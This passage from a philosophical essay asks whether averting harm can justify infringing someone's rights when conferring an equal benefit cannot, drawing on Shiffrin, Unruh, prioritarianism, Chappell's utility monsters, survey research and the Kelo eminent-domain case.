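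Shiffrin objects that comparisons cannot explain why harm matters more than the absence of a benefit. Two people might end up in the same position, one because he fell to it and the other because he failed to rise above it. Neither expected anything else, and neither deserved it. Shiffrin asks why the fall should matter more. She means this as a problem for people who identify harm with loss, but it is also the question of whether protecting people can justify more than enriching them. She accepts the implication and classes protecting and maintaining benefits with providing them. Shiffrin thinks that if it is wrong to injure an unconscious patient to give her a remarkable ability, it is also wrong to injure her to preserve one, unless the patient identifies with the ability so strongly that losing it would be a harm.

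A friend of the single scale does have a reply, which MIT OpenCourseWare's handout sketches. We could pick a zero point on the scale and give changes below it more weight than equal changes above it. This produces an asymmetry, but it matters a great deal where we put the zero. The table shows what happens to the three gains of 100 points if everything below zero counts double. (The handout's curve also flattens out at both ends, which I have left out of the arithmetic.)

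| Gain | Zero at the person's present position | Zero at the neutral level |
|---|---|---|
| Relief, from −100 to 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Protection, +150 instead of +50 | 200 | 100 |
| Enrichment, from +50 to +150 | 100 | 100 |

If zero is wherever the person is now, protection gets extra weight, but relieving lifelong misery gets none, because its victim has nothing to lose. If zero is the neutral level, relief gets the extra weight and protection doesn't. Neither choice separates both protection and relief from enrichment. Another worry, raised in the handout, is that the shape of the curve is only a fact about our psychology. People mind losing things more than never having had them, but this doesn't show that a stranger should have to bear more to prevent a loss.

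Neither column quite captures Shiffrin's view, because she doesn't think harm begins where a person's overall welfare drops below some level. A billionaire with a broken leg has suffered a harm even if his life is still going very well. So on her view we can't classify a case of protection by its numbers alone. Preventing a crippling injury that would take someone from +150 to +50 averts a harm, but preventing her yacht from sinking probably doesn't, even if losing it would lower her welfare just as much.

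The non-comparative view also needs further explanation. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, agrees that causing a miserable child to exist harms the child, even though the child would not otherwise have been better off. But if this harm is a strong reason not to create miserable people, then the good condition of happy people seems to be a reason to create them, and most people deny that there is any such reason. The same problem arises for people who already exist. Even if pain is bad in itself and not just worse than something else, joy is also good in itself, so we still need to know why pain should count for more. Shiffrin's claim about the will is an answer, though it seems to fit adult humans better than it fits a calf with a broken leg.

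### Can failing to benefit someone be a harm?

The comparative account implies that Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs he had meant to give him. Most philosophers treat this as an objection. In *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, Feit (2017) accepts the implication and tries to explain away our reluctance to believe it. He calls these cases *preventive harms*. He also lists being passed over for a promotion among ordinary examples of harm, and that too may hurt a person only by keeping good things from her.

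The widely held belief that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them raises a difficulty here. If Batman's decision to keep his own golf clubs after all is a harm, then either he had a serious moral reason not to keep them or some harms hardly matter morally. Feit thinks his view is consistent with several plausible positions on how much harm matters. His defense gives harm a smaller role in moral theory than philosophers usually do, and *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that it fails.

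Unruh, who counts both bad conditions and losses as harms, would say that Robin has merely missed out. She compares stopping an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain, with stopping the driver who is bringing his Christmas present. Bob suffers a harm while he waits for the ambulance, but without the present he only lacks a benefit. In another case, Ann prevents Bob from buying what would have been the winning lottery ticket. Unruh says that Bob suffers no harm, and that we object to Ann's active interference instead. This seems to explain well why a missed benefit looks like a harm in many cases. Nobody has interfered with the contented swimmer, who just doesn't have a boat.

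Other philosophers keep the comparison but try to avoid the result about Batman. In *Harming as making worse off*, Duncan Purves proposes that an event harms someone only if it *makes* her have the level of well-being she has, not if it merely *allows* her to have it. Justin Klocksiem, who also discusses the golf clubs in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), distinguishes a harm occurring from an agent doing harm. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this distinction.

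Even if one of these repairs works, it will not establish the asymmetry thesis, just as Thomson's distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them did not. A passer-by who walks away merely allows one swimmer to drown and the other to miss the island, so both refusals belong to the same category. The thesis requires a distinction between saving the first swimmer from drowning and helping the second reach the island.

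### Does saving a life only provide more good things?

The hardest problem for the thesis is McMahan's point that saving a life seems to provide pure benefits rather than avert an intrinsic harm. Suppose the drowning swimmer would die painlessly, but would have forty more years at +50 if she lived. Most philosophers who think her death would be bad for her think so because it would deprive her of those years. Now suppose a contented woman also has forty years ahead of her at +50, and someone could raise each of those years to +100. Both women would gain 40 × 50 = 2,000 points of good life, and neither will suffer if nobody helps. If the first gain can justify taking a boat, the thesis has to explain why the second can't.

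If missing out on these goods is a harm to both women, there is no asymmetry between them. If it is a harm to neither, the passer-by may not borrow a boat to save a life under the strong thesis. The weak thesis would allow the rescue, since a life is a very large benefit, but it would still give the swimmer's forty years no more weight than the other woman's extra happiness.

Feit can say that it harms both. He thinks that death harms people after they have died, because the dead have a welfare level of zero. If so, dying in the middle of a happy life is a fall in welfare from +50 to 0, and saving the swimmer protects them from harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that the dead have any level of welfare, and argue that Unruh's account therefore fails to count death as a harm.

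Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, offers several replies. The one that concedes the most is that death is strictly speaking the prevention of a benefit, and that we call it a harm partly because killing is such a grave wrong. This may be reasonable when one person kills another, but it doesn't help with the swimmer, because she is in danger from a cramp and nobody is wronging her.

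Unruh next replies, drawing on a remark of Thomson's, that a person's present chances of good or ill affect how well off she is now. A flourishing life that is about to end is worse than one that will continue, so the swimmer loses something she already has when her prospects disappear. Unruh also suggests that people may be entitled to their continued lives, in which case losing the future means losing something already theirs.

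If this works for death, it should also work for protection. Someone about to fall from +150 to +50 had good prospects and loses them, much as the swimmer does. But prospects are hard to pin down. Shiffrin imagines that Harry is about to save her when somebody stops him. We could say this leaves her worse off than before, because before she was about to be saved. Shiffrin replies that this amounts to saying she would have been better off if Harry had succeeded, which is the counterfactual view again. Similarly, once the passer-by has her hand on the boat, the contented swimmer has a prospect of seeing the island.

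The reply also leaves out some people whom we clearly ought to save. Imagine a woman born with a heart defect that will kill her at thirty. On her thirtieth birthday, a new drug becomes available that would give her forty more years. Until then she had no prospect of living those years, but taking the drug from a stranger's porch to save her seems no worse than taking it for someone who fell ill last week. An entitlement to go on living would explain this only if it included a claim to be saved from disease as well as a claim not to be killed, and Thomson denied that anyone has a natural claim to be saved.

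Counting every loss as a harm also creates a loophole. Suppose one may not take a boat to enrich the contented swimmer, but may take it to keep her from losing what she has. Then someone could make her ecstatic for a minute by other means, and take the boat to keep her that way. Unruh discusses a similar case, in which a man named Cesar takes a pill that raises his welfare from 0 to 10 before it settles at 1. She holds that the drop to 1 is a harm, but that it matters less because it is normal and expected. This is sensible, but it means that preventing a loss has special weight only if the person could have counted on keeping what she would lose.

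One could also put death directly on the list of bad conditions, as Elizabeth Harman and Shiffrin do. This gives saving lives special standing but still groups protection with enrichment, as Shiffrin wants. It also fits her account of why harms are bad, since death ends a person's efforts to shape her life more thoroughly than anything else does.

But how bad this condition is surely depends on whether the swimmer, if rescued, would live for another forty years or die of something else within the hour. Kamm similarly said that nobody should turn the trolley and kill a man to give five people one more instant of life. If the good years ahead determine how much a rescue can justify, then much of the justification comes from those years, even if death is a harm. Someone who takes this view needs to explain why future happiness counts in full when the alternative is death but for little or nothing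 when the alternative is a less happy life.

**Interests already formed.** Perhaps the explanation is that the swimmer's death would cut short her plans, friendships and unfinished work, whereas the extra happiness available to the contented woman may not correspond to anything she cares about yet. On this view, protecting people from loss is not always equally important. A violinist about to lose her fine hearing may have built her whole life around it, while an investor about to lose a tenth of his fortune may never notice. This matches Shiffrin's remark that a person can identify with a benefit so strongly that losing it becomes a harm.

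But people form interests in pure benefits too. If the contented swimmer has dreamed of seeing the island since she was six, missing it may frustrate her more than losing some comfort she takes for granted. And infants have no plans, but nobody thinks this makes it harder to justify taking a boat to save an infant. Formed interests probably do make many deaths and losses worse, but they don't distinguish harms from missed benefits.

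**Urgency.** Scanlon's monument example suggests a different approach. He argues that the strength of a person's claim to our help depends on the kind of interest at stake, not just on how much she cares about it. Her need for food is more *urgent* than her wish for a monument, even if she would rather have the monument. We could say that survival is also urgent, whatever the person expected and however few plans she has. This gives the right result for the infant and the woman with the heart defect, without requiring us to decide whether the dead have a welfare level.

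On this view, whether protection can justify as much as a rescue depends on what the person is about to lose. Keeping someone's sight is urgent even if she would remain happy without it, but keeping her summer house is not urgent, even if she would lose the same 100 points without it. So urgency would not support a general principle that averting losses justifies more than conferring benefits. Some pure benefits might also be urgent. Shiffrin suggests that we may have duties to help provide the education and the range of options that people need to develop their capacities. A bright child who has never been to school could have an urgent interest in going, whether or not we call her present condition a harm.

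Urgency seems to me the most promising of the available replies, but it does not yet explain why some interests are urgent and others aren't. It also relies on the example of the man who wants a monument, but he is going hungry, so we might prefer to feed him more because he is badly off than because of the kind of good that food is.

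## Is the real difference how badly off the recipient is?

In many examples, including Scanlon's hungry man, the person with the stronger case for help is also worse off. The swimmer with a cramp is in pain, while the swimmer who wants to see the island is enjoying herself. Perhaps we are responding to how badly off each person is, and the distinction between averting harms and conferring benefits is irrelevant. This idea has two versions. In the first, a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the second, suffering is worse than an equal amount of happiness is good.

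### Priority to the worse off

*Prioritarianism* is the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Philosophers generally understand it as a way of ranking outcomes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), so using it to explain when we may infringe a claim extends the view. A person's priority depends on how badly off she is, not on how she compares with others. Derek Parfit, who formulated the view, compared being badly off to living at a high altitude, where people find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

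Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, attacks prioritarianism but first gives a simple example that supports it. We can give a very large benefit to someone who is badly off, or an equally large benefit plus the pleasure of one lick of a lollipop to someone who is very well off. If only the size of the benefit mattered, we should help the person who is well off. Most of us would rather help the person who is badly off.

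Suppose, for example, that a point of welfare counts for 1.5 when the recipient is at −100, 1 at the neutral level and 0.5 at +100, falling steadily to nothing at +200. Relief, which raises someone from −100 to 0, then counts for 125 points, while enrichment, which raises someone from +50 to +150, counts for 50. If the threshold for taking the boat is 60, we may take it for relief but not for enrichment, and this result doesn't rely on the idea of harm.

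Protection, however, also counts for only 50. As Pummer explains the view, a person's priority depends on how well off she would be without the benefit. Without it, the woman who is about to fall from +150 would end up at +50, where the other woman already is. (Measuring from her present position would give her even less priority.) On a view that instead gave double weight to averting harm, as Unruh understands harm, relief and protection would count for 200 each and enrichment for 100.

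So priority alone can't explain why someone would take the boat for protection but not for enrichment, though it is enough to explain why someone would take it only for relief. Someone who would take it for all three either rejects the asymmetry or thinks that 100 points of any good is enough to justify borrowing a boat.

Intuitions about protection are not very firm. Suppose a contented woman has nearly finished writing a novel, and her only copy is drifting across the lake in a box. If it sinks, she will remain happy, though her life will be less good than it would have been. Taking a stranger's boat to fetch the novel seems easier to justify than taking it for an outing, which favors the harm-based view. But she has put years of work into the novel, so the reason might be her existing interest in it. If the box instead contained a lottery prize she had won that morning, the case for taking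 the boat would seem weaker.

### Two utility monsters

Small examples like these leave open whether we would still be reluctant if the benefits were enormous. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism with the example of a *utility monster*, which gains vastly more welfare from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Utilitarians want the greatest total welfare, so they seem committed to feeding everyone to the monster, which Nozick thought was plainly unacceptable.

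In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) tries to isolate what is distinctive about Nozick's utility monster objection. Many examples used against utilitarianism involve huge sacrifices and apparent rights violations, but in Nozick's a single individual also outweighs everyone else. Chappell sets the other worries aside and asks whether that is really so absurd.

Parfit had already questioned whether anyone could be as well off as the monster is supposed to be. Chappell can't imagine it either, and he thinks spreading the benefits over time makes it only a little easier to imagine. Suppose each sacrifice gives the monster another century of excellent life. Giving up a guaranteed fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred good years or instant death would still be foolish, although the expected number of years is the same. Perhaps the projects that matter most to a life fit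 into a normal lifespan, and the years after that are only a bonus.

Suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. Chappell therefore imagines a Negative Utility Monster, or NUM, who is unkillable, lives as long as we care to suppose and suffers immensely at every moment. We have a large pile of unowned resources, and any resource that could spare a human a week of mild suffering could instead spare NUM a year of torturous agony. Utilitarianism implies that NUM should get the whole pile, and Chappell finds this very plausible. If he is right, one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's, so something else must explain our reaction to Nozick's monster.

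Chappell suggests two explanations. The first is that positive welfare has an upper limit, or at least that we can't help imagining one. When we read about Nozick's monster, we picture a creature becoming slightly happier, and we rightly judge that this isn't worth everyone's lives. The second is for readers who insist that they can imagine unlimited happiness and still find the sacrifice wrong. Nozick's monster starts from a neutral or good condition, whereas NUM is the worst-off individual in existence, so prioritarians will give NUM's interests far more weight.

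If the first explanation is correct, we can't learn anything about gains of equal size from the two monsters, because we have never really compared a huge benefit with an equally huge relief. The resources example doesn't compare them either. A year without agony is a much larger gain than a week without mild suffering, so even someone who cares only about size will favor NUM. The second explanation bears directly on the asymmetry, but it appeals to how badly off NUM is, not to the prevention of harm.

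We can separate these with a third monster, which is already in bliss and will sink to ordinary contentment unless we feed it. Feeding it would protect it from an enormous loss, but sacrificing people for its sake seems just as bad as sacrificing them for Nozick's monster. When others have so much at stake, the fact that the monster will be fine either way seems to matter much more than the fact that it stands to lose something. This fits priority better than it fits a view on which protection matters as much as relief.

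Some of the resistance to utility monsters may have nothing to do with happiness. In another of Chappell's examples, NUM is at −220 and nine other individuals are at −200. Each of ten resources could relieve two points of suffering for NUM or one point for anybody else. Giving everything to NUM would bring all ten individuals to −200, while sharing equally would leave NUM at −218 and the others at −199. Some people prefer to share, even though this relieves only 11 points of suffering instead of 20 and gives less to the individual who is worst off. Chappell disagrees because he thinks it is unfair to treat someone with greater needs the same as everyone else. But if their preference is reasonable, utility monsters bother us partly because one individual gets everything, which can be objectionable even when everyone is suffering.

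### When people already own what the monster needs

The resources in Chappell's example belong to nobody because he wants to keep rights out of it. His verdict is therefore about how to distribute unowned resources, and it doesn't follow that we may take resources from people who have a claim to them.

Chappell does go on to consider a case in which people already hold the resources that NUM needs and will die if they give them up. There will be no future generations in any case, so humanity can either enjoy a last few years or end early to relieve NUM's remaining suffering. Chappell grants that the utilitarian verdict, that we must all sacrifice ourselves, is now "much less obviously correct", but he still thinks utilitarians can defend it without embarrassment. Their critics may be biased toward the status quo, since it is hard to see why NUM should have to endure centuries of agony just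 because we happen to hold the resources.

That question is persuasive when the resource is an oil field whose owner did nothing to put the oil there. It is less persuasive when the resource is someone's body or the food that keeps him alive, and most people who believe in rights would say that his connection to these is more than luck. The two versions of the example also differ in more than ownership, since each human goes without a week's relief from mild suffering in the first, while everyone dies in the second.

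A milder version fixes this. Suppose NUM would get a year's relief from agony if someone borrowed every boat on the lake for an afternoon without asking the owners. That seems clearly permissible. Now suppose borrowing the boats would instead give Nozick's monster, who is already content, a year of bliss. Many people would hesitate, as they do over the trip to the island. So the asymmetry remains even when the claims are weak and the gains are large, though people who hesitate may again be imagining a modest kind of bliss.

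### The slightest relief for the worst off

Chappell acknowledges in a footnote that priority has its own monster. If someone is badly off enough, the slightest relief for him might justify imposing great harms on everyone else. Philip Swenson, commenting on Chappell's blog post *Num Nums* (2021), describes a similar creature he uses in teaching. It is more miserable than any of us, and making it slightly less miserable would take almost all our resources.

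Pummer develops this into an argument against prioritarianism. Suppose Jane is the worst-off person alive, so miserable that her life is worth not living. Someone who was just as miserable at every moment but lived much longer would be far worse off than Jane, and there is no limit to how badly off a possible person could be. Prioritarians will prefer a slightly smaller benefit for someone much worse off than Jane to a very large benefit for Jane. They will then prefer a slightly smaller benefit than that for someone much worse off still, and so on. If each benefit in the series is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last is better than the first. But the first would spare Jane many years of misery, while the last might only spare a mild headache for a *priority monster*, someone vastly worse off than Jane.

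Prioritarians could reply by limiting how much weight a person's misery can have. If no point counts for more than 10, relieving a one-point headache counts for at most 10 and can't outweigh a benefit to Jane that counts for 100 or more. But then at some step in the series, a slightly smaller benefit for a person who is much worse off must count for less than the benefit before it. Pummer argues that the intuition against this judgment is at least as strong as the intuition that we can ignore the extra lick of the lollipop, so prioritarians who trust their intuitions about ordinary cases should reject the judgment.

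This counts against the view, but we may be able to accept it. We have met people like Jane, but nobody has met people like those near the far end of the series, so our intuitions about them may be unreliable. Rights also protect people in some ways that a ranking of outcomes does not. Even if relieving the monster's headache were the better outcome, Kamm's view that a sore throat is irrelevant to a choice between lives suggests a similar limit on the gains that could justify taking a life.

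### Badly off when?

Prioritarians also have to decide whether what matters is how well off someone is now or over her whole life. The swimmer with a cramp might have had a wonderful life so far, with many good years to come, and be badly off only for this hour. Taking a boat to help her still seems fine, so if priority explains why, it must be priority to those who are badly off at the time.

A painless drowning seems to require the opposite. Suppose the drowning swimmer and the contented woman from the previous section are both thirty and have always been at +50. Without help, the swimmer's lifetime total will be 1,500 points, while the contented woman will live another forty years and reach 3,500. Each could gain 2,000. Priority based on whole lives gives more weight to the swimmer's gain. This is an attractive explanation of why we may take the boat for her, because it doesn't require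 us to classify death as a harm.

This view does less well with a drowning woman of eighty. She has already had 4,000 points, so the view gives her a weaker claim to priority than the contented woman of thirty, and she has fewer years left to gain. Yet hardly anyone would think that taking a boat to save her life is harder to justify than taking one to make the younger woman happier.

Giving extra weight to suffering explains the cramp differently. Woodard points out in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being* that this view and prioritarianism diverge when someone suffers but has a good life overall. They also diverge when someone has a bad life and could be given a pleasure that leaves the suffering as it is. An example of the second case is a woman in lifelong, incurable pain who would love to see the island. The outing would give her joy without easing the pain.

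The table shows whether each explanation gives extra weight to a gain. Where the answer is "disputed", it depends largely on whether the dead have a level of welfare.

| Taking the boat to | Priority, by present condition | Priority, by whole life | Extra weight for suffering | Extra weight for averting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a fortunate swimmer a painful hour | yes | no | yes | yes |
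| Save a happy thirty-year-old from a painless death | disputed | yes | no | disputed |
| Keep a very happy woman from becoming fairly happy | no | no | no | yes |
| Give an outing to a woman in incurable pain | yes | yes | no | no |
| Give an outing to a contented swimmer | no | no | no | no |

Borrowing the boat for the woman in pain seems more acceptable than borrowing it for the contented swimmer, and only priority explains this. Extra weight for suffering can't explain the painless drowning case, because nobody in it suffers. No single column gives extra weight in every case where taking the boat seems easiest to justify. "Averting a harm" may be a convenient label for several different things that can each make a gain matter more.

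### Is suffering worse than happiness is good?

Whether suffering has extra weight is itself controversial. Karl Popper, whom Woodard quotes, thought promoting happiness is "much less urgent than the rendering of help to those who suffer". Jamie Mayerfeld supports this view by imagining a drug with no drawbacks that produces joy as intense as the pain anesthesia prevents. It seems clear to Mayerfeld that providing the drug would matter less than providing anesthesia.

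The comparison works only if we can match an amount of joy with an amount of pain. Woodard tries this with half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold, but he can't say confidently whether adding both to his life would make it better or worse. He also suspects that if the two seem equally intense to him, that judgment already reflects how much they matter to him.

Pain may lower a person's welfare more than an equally intense pleasure raises it. If so, anesthesia is a larger gain than the joy drug, and its greater importance is no evidence for the asymmetry thesis, which concerns gains of the same size. Only a separate claim would support the thesis, namely that suffering matters more morally than happiness even when both change a person's welfare by the same amount.

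Woodard distinguishes two forms of this moral claim. A *constant asymmetry* gives every unit of suffering the same extra weight, so the weight changes suddenly at the neutral level. On a *variable asymmetry*, which Mayerfeld accepts, relieving suffering matters more the more someone suffers, and adding happiness matters less the happier someone is. The variable form avoids the sudden change, and in most cases its implications are much like those of giving priority to the worse off.

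Toby Ord objects to both. Suppose you are hungry but want to see the end of a film. Staying causes you 6 points of discomfort and gives you 10 points of enjoyment, so it is better for you. But if suffering counts double, staying is morally worse, because the discomfort counts as 12. Ord finds this absurd. He adds that in a similar case with many people, a change could be better for every one of them and still count as making things worse. Woodard calls the objection powerful but not decisive.

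One could answer Ord's objection by giving suffering extra weight only when one person's suffering competes with another's happiness. When you stay for the film, you get the enjoyment that makes up for your hunger, but when someone takes a boat for fun, the owner bears the loss. The objection is therefore less troubling for a principle about infringing rights than for a general theory of what makes the world better. This answer still needs a reason why the extra weight should depend on whether the suffering and the happiness belong to different people.

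Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines an argument for a much more extreme conclusion, that no amount of happiness could make up for a single life with enough suffering. The argument has two main premises. First, some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Second, adding any number of good lives to the world makes it worse overall if we also add enough lives that are not worth living.

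The rest is mostly arithmetic. If a single tortured life were no worse than, say, a million slightly bad lives, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones, which the first premise rules out. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. It follows that one tortured life can too. (The argument also assumes that we can always rank two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that they don't depend on people who are unaffected.)

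Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, which seems to imply that humanity's dying out would be better than risking one more tortured life. He thinks that giving up the other assumptions would help only to a limited extent, and that we probably have to reject one of the main premises. We could accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones, or that some lives are good enough to make up for any number of lives that are only just not worth living.

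Mogensen also discusses Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Some philosophers take our horror at this to show that no amount of happiness can outweigh such suffering. Mogensen thinks we are horrified because the citizens wrong the child. He imagines instead that she lives in a distant country and that the city could help her only by destroying its own happiness. He no longer has the same reaction, although she suffers just as much. If he is right, our horror has more to do with using people for the benefit of others than with the weight of suffering, and we can't cite the story to show that relieving suffering justifies infringing rights when enriching people's lives does not.

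There are also less ambitious explanations of why relief seems more important. R. N. Smart suggested that people agree more readily about evils than about goods. A passer-by can be fairly sure that someone with a cramp wants help, but not that an outing will be as enjoyable as promised. The boat cases stipulate that the gains are equal and certain, but our intuitions may not reflect this. Woodard notes that the philosophers who make such claims cite no evidence for them.

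The evolutionary asymmetry objection doesn't refute the claim that suffering matters more than happiness of the same intensity. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* responds to the argument that suffering only seems weightier because evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. According to the objection, the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering would be equally intense, and beings with a different evolutionary history need not share our asymmetry. Even if that is true, it only concerns how intense experiences can get.

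### What people say when asked

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested how ordinary people weigh suffering against happiness. They divided 474 Americans into two groups. The first group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. On average, they said about 76 percent of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. The second group imagined that each person had both kinds of experience, and gave almost the same answer for the share of each life that would have to be happy.

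Torture is arguably more intense than falling in love, so these answers don't show that suffering has extra moral weight. In a later study with 278 participants, Caviola and colleagues used mild experiences and stated that they were equally intense, so that an hour of one would cancel out an hour of the other for the people who had them. On average, participants still wanted about 62 percent of people in a population, or about 60 percent of the time in a life, to be happy, which suggests that they gave suffering roughly one and a half times the weight of happiness. But the most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered 50 or 51, so many people apparently saw no asymmetry once the experiences were equally intense.

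A third study, with 356 participants, casts doubt on whether such percentages measure weights at all. It used a scale from −100 to +100, with mild happiness at +1 and mild unhappiness at −1. The table compares the average answers with the percentage at which happiness and suffering would balance if every point counted equally.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average percentage required | Break-even percentage |
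|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72 | 50 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65 | 50 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62 | about 1 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82 | about 99 |

When the happiness was extreme and the suffering barely noticeable, participants still wanted a clear majority to be happy. When the happiness was barely noticeable and the suffering extreme, they accepted a world in which nearly a fifth of the people were in the worst agony imaginable. If these answers measured the weight of suffering, participants would be giving it more than a hundred times the weight of happiness in the first case and much less weight than happiness in the second. More likely, they were partly thinking about what proportion of a population ought to be happy. Caviola and colleagues emphasize a different result, that participants demanded more happy people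 when both conditions were extreme than when both were mild. They compare this with the psychological principle that bad things get worse faster than good things get better, and refer to Hurka's *Asymmetries in Value* (2010).

The asymmetry also vanished when the researchers changed the task. They asked 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people at the neutral level, and to rate the result from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 and 3.08 for adding someone at −100, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. Reinstein, summarizing two outside evaluations of the research, calls it a strong start that needs more follow-up.

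All these questions are about which worlds are better. Caviola and colleagues note that people may think a world is better and still think it impermissible to bring it about. They describe a small pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman that comes closer to the question of rights. Fourteen people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In the first version, it would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and in the second, it would give ten others a minute each. All fourteen refused to press it. When asked what would change their minds, nobody would accept less than 800 minutes of pleasure in the first version, and all but one said that no number of people would be enough in the second.

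Participants were not asked about a button that would cause one person pain to spare others pain, so we can't tell whether they objected to harming someone for the sake of pleasure or to harming someone at all. The result is therefore weaker support for the strong thesis than it appears.

Jonathan Baron's research suggests that the second objection is common. Baron and Jurney (1993), in *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, described hypothetical coercive reforms, such as prohibitive laws, to participants. Some refused to support reforms that they themselves thought would improve matters. They explained that the reform would harm some group, take away a choice that people have a right to make, or distribute burdens and benefits unfairly. Baron (1995), in *Blind justice*, likewise reports that people are reluctant to harm some in order to help others, even when the harm is smaller than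 the help. He describes the forgone help as the harm that results from not acting. This description uses the counterfactual baseline, so it does not separate relief from enrichment.

*The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a study of lay attitudes to rationing in neonatal intensive care, cites research in Norway and the United States in which people divided an increase in health funding between two illnesses. They favored patients with the more severe illness, even if those patients would benefit less. Prioritarians would predict this. But treating either illness averts a harm, so the result doesn't show how people would compare treatment with making healthy people happier.

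More recent experiments suggest that how much suffering matters to people depends on who is suffering. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies with 472 participants, who judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it. For human victims, the difference was much smaller or went the other way. The pattern partly reflected the kind of mind participants attributed to the victim, and partly a special aversion to the loss of human lives. If suffering simply mattered more than the loss of future happiness, there would be no obvious reason for people to rank torture and killing differently for animals and humans.

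None of these experiments varies whether an infringement would bring relief, protection or enrichment while holding the gain and the victim's loss constant. Even an experiment that did so could not by itself show which infringements are permissible. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* points out that experimental findings do not entail moral conclusions, though they can help us test moral principles against widely shared judgments. A utilitarian could say that people who refuse to take the boat for the contented swimmer make the same mistake as people who reject a reform they know to be an improvement. A believer in rights could reply that the people who rejected the reform had noticed something the utilitarian left out.

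## Can a large enough benefit ever justify infringing a right?

According to the strong thesis, no benefit to people who are already doing well can justify infringing someone else's claim. The experiments did not test this directly, but laws and everyday habits provide some evidence because they often impose a loss on one person so that others can gain.

### Choice of evils

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, includes a *choice of evils* defense. Under section 3.02, conduct that would otherwise be a crime is justifiable if the person believes it necessary to avoid a harm or evil to himself or someone else, and if that harm is greater than the one the legislature meant to prevent by making the conduct a crime. The defense is unavailable if the law already has a specific rule for the situation or if the legislature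 plainly meant to exclude it. Someone who took a boat without permission to save a drowning swimmer could use this defense, but the Code has no parallel defense for someone who breaks the law to make another person happier.

State versions tend to be narrower. The *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes has nearly the same wording but requires the harm to be imminent. Delaware's version, which appears on PocketLaw's *Justification* page, covers only emergency measures against an imminent injury that is not the defendant's fault. The case for avoiding that injury must also "clearly outweigh" the case for avoiding the harm that the law defining the offense is meant to prevent.

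Although this law seems to reflect the strong thesis, legislatures also have practical reasons to leave benefits out. Someone planning an outing can ask the boat's owner, pay him or go another day, while someone in an emergency has no time to find him. A defense for benefits would also let a thief argue in court that he enjoys the television more than its owner did. A legislature could reasonably exclude benefits for these reasons even if a large enough benefit would sometimes make the act morally permissible. The defense also excludes some averted harms. In Hawaii, someone who steals a drug to prevent an illness that would begin in ten years would struggle to show that the harm was imminent.

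### Taking property to create benefits

Governments often take property to provide benefits. When a town taxes its residents to build a park or put on fireworks, for example, it is mostly making contented people happier. If taxation infringes a claim, then either some benefits can justify infringing claims, and the strong thesis is false, or the town shouldn't tax people for these purposes.

Compulsory purchase, which Americans call eminent domain, can take much more from people, including their homes. The Fifth Amendment allows it only for "public use" and with just compensation. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court considered whether economic development counts as a public use. The city of New London, Connecticut, planned to redevelop 90 acres of waterfront beside a new Pfizer research center, with a hotel, shops, marinas, offices and about 80 homes. It expected the project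 to create more than 1,000 jobs. Nine owners of 15 properties refused to sell. One of them, Wilhelmina Dery, was born in her house in 1918 and had lived there all her life. Nobody claimed that any of the properties was in poor condition.

The city won by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, could find no principled way to distinguish economic development from other public purposes the Court had accepted. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought there was one. The Court had twice let governments take land and pass it to new private owners, but in both cases the existing use was doing "affirmative harm" to society. In one, 64.3 percent of the dwellings in a Washington neighborhood were beyond repair. In the other, 22 landowners held 72.5 percent of the land titles on Oahu, and the state legislature had found that this concentration was inflating prices. Dery's well-kept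 house did no harm to anyone. O'Connor warned that if benefits alone were enough, nothing would stop a state from replacing any Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton.

O'Connor's distinction resembles the asymmetry thesis, but she asks whether the property itself is the source of a harm. Her test is closer to liability than to a lesser-evil justification, which doesn't require the property to have caused the harm, just as the boat did not cause the swimmer's cramp. She also accepts that a government may take land for a road or a hospital that it will own, even if the owner is harming nobody, so she would presumably let a city take a house to build a public park. Even the dissent therefore gives the strong thesis little support.

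Much of what New London hoped to achieve was relief, like ending one of Hurka's recessions, so the case isn't one of pure enrichment either. The city's unemployment rate was nearly double the state's, and the closure of a naval center had removed more than 1,500 jobs. But O'Connor pointed out that the majority's reasoning would apply equally to a prosperous city that wanted to become more prosperous. According to FindLaw, many states later passed laws to limit takings for economic development. These laws may reflect objections to losing homes for other people's benefit, but people may also have objected to the government favoring private developers.

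### Can the strong thesis allow for taxes and compulsory purchase?

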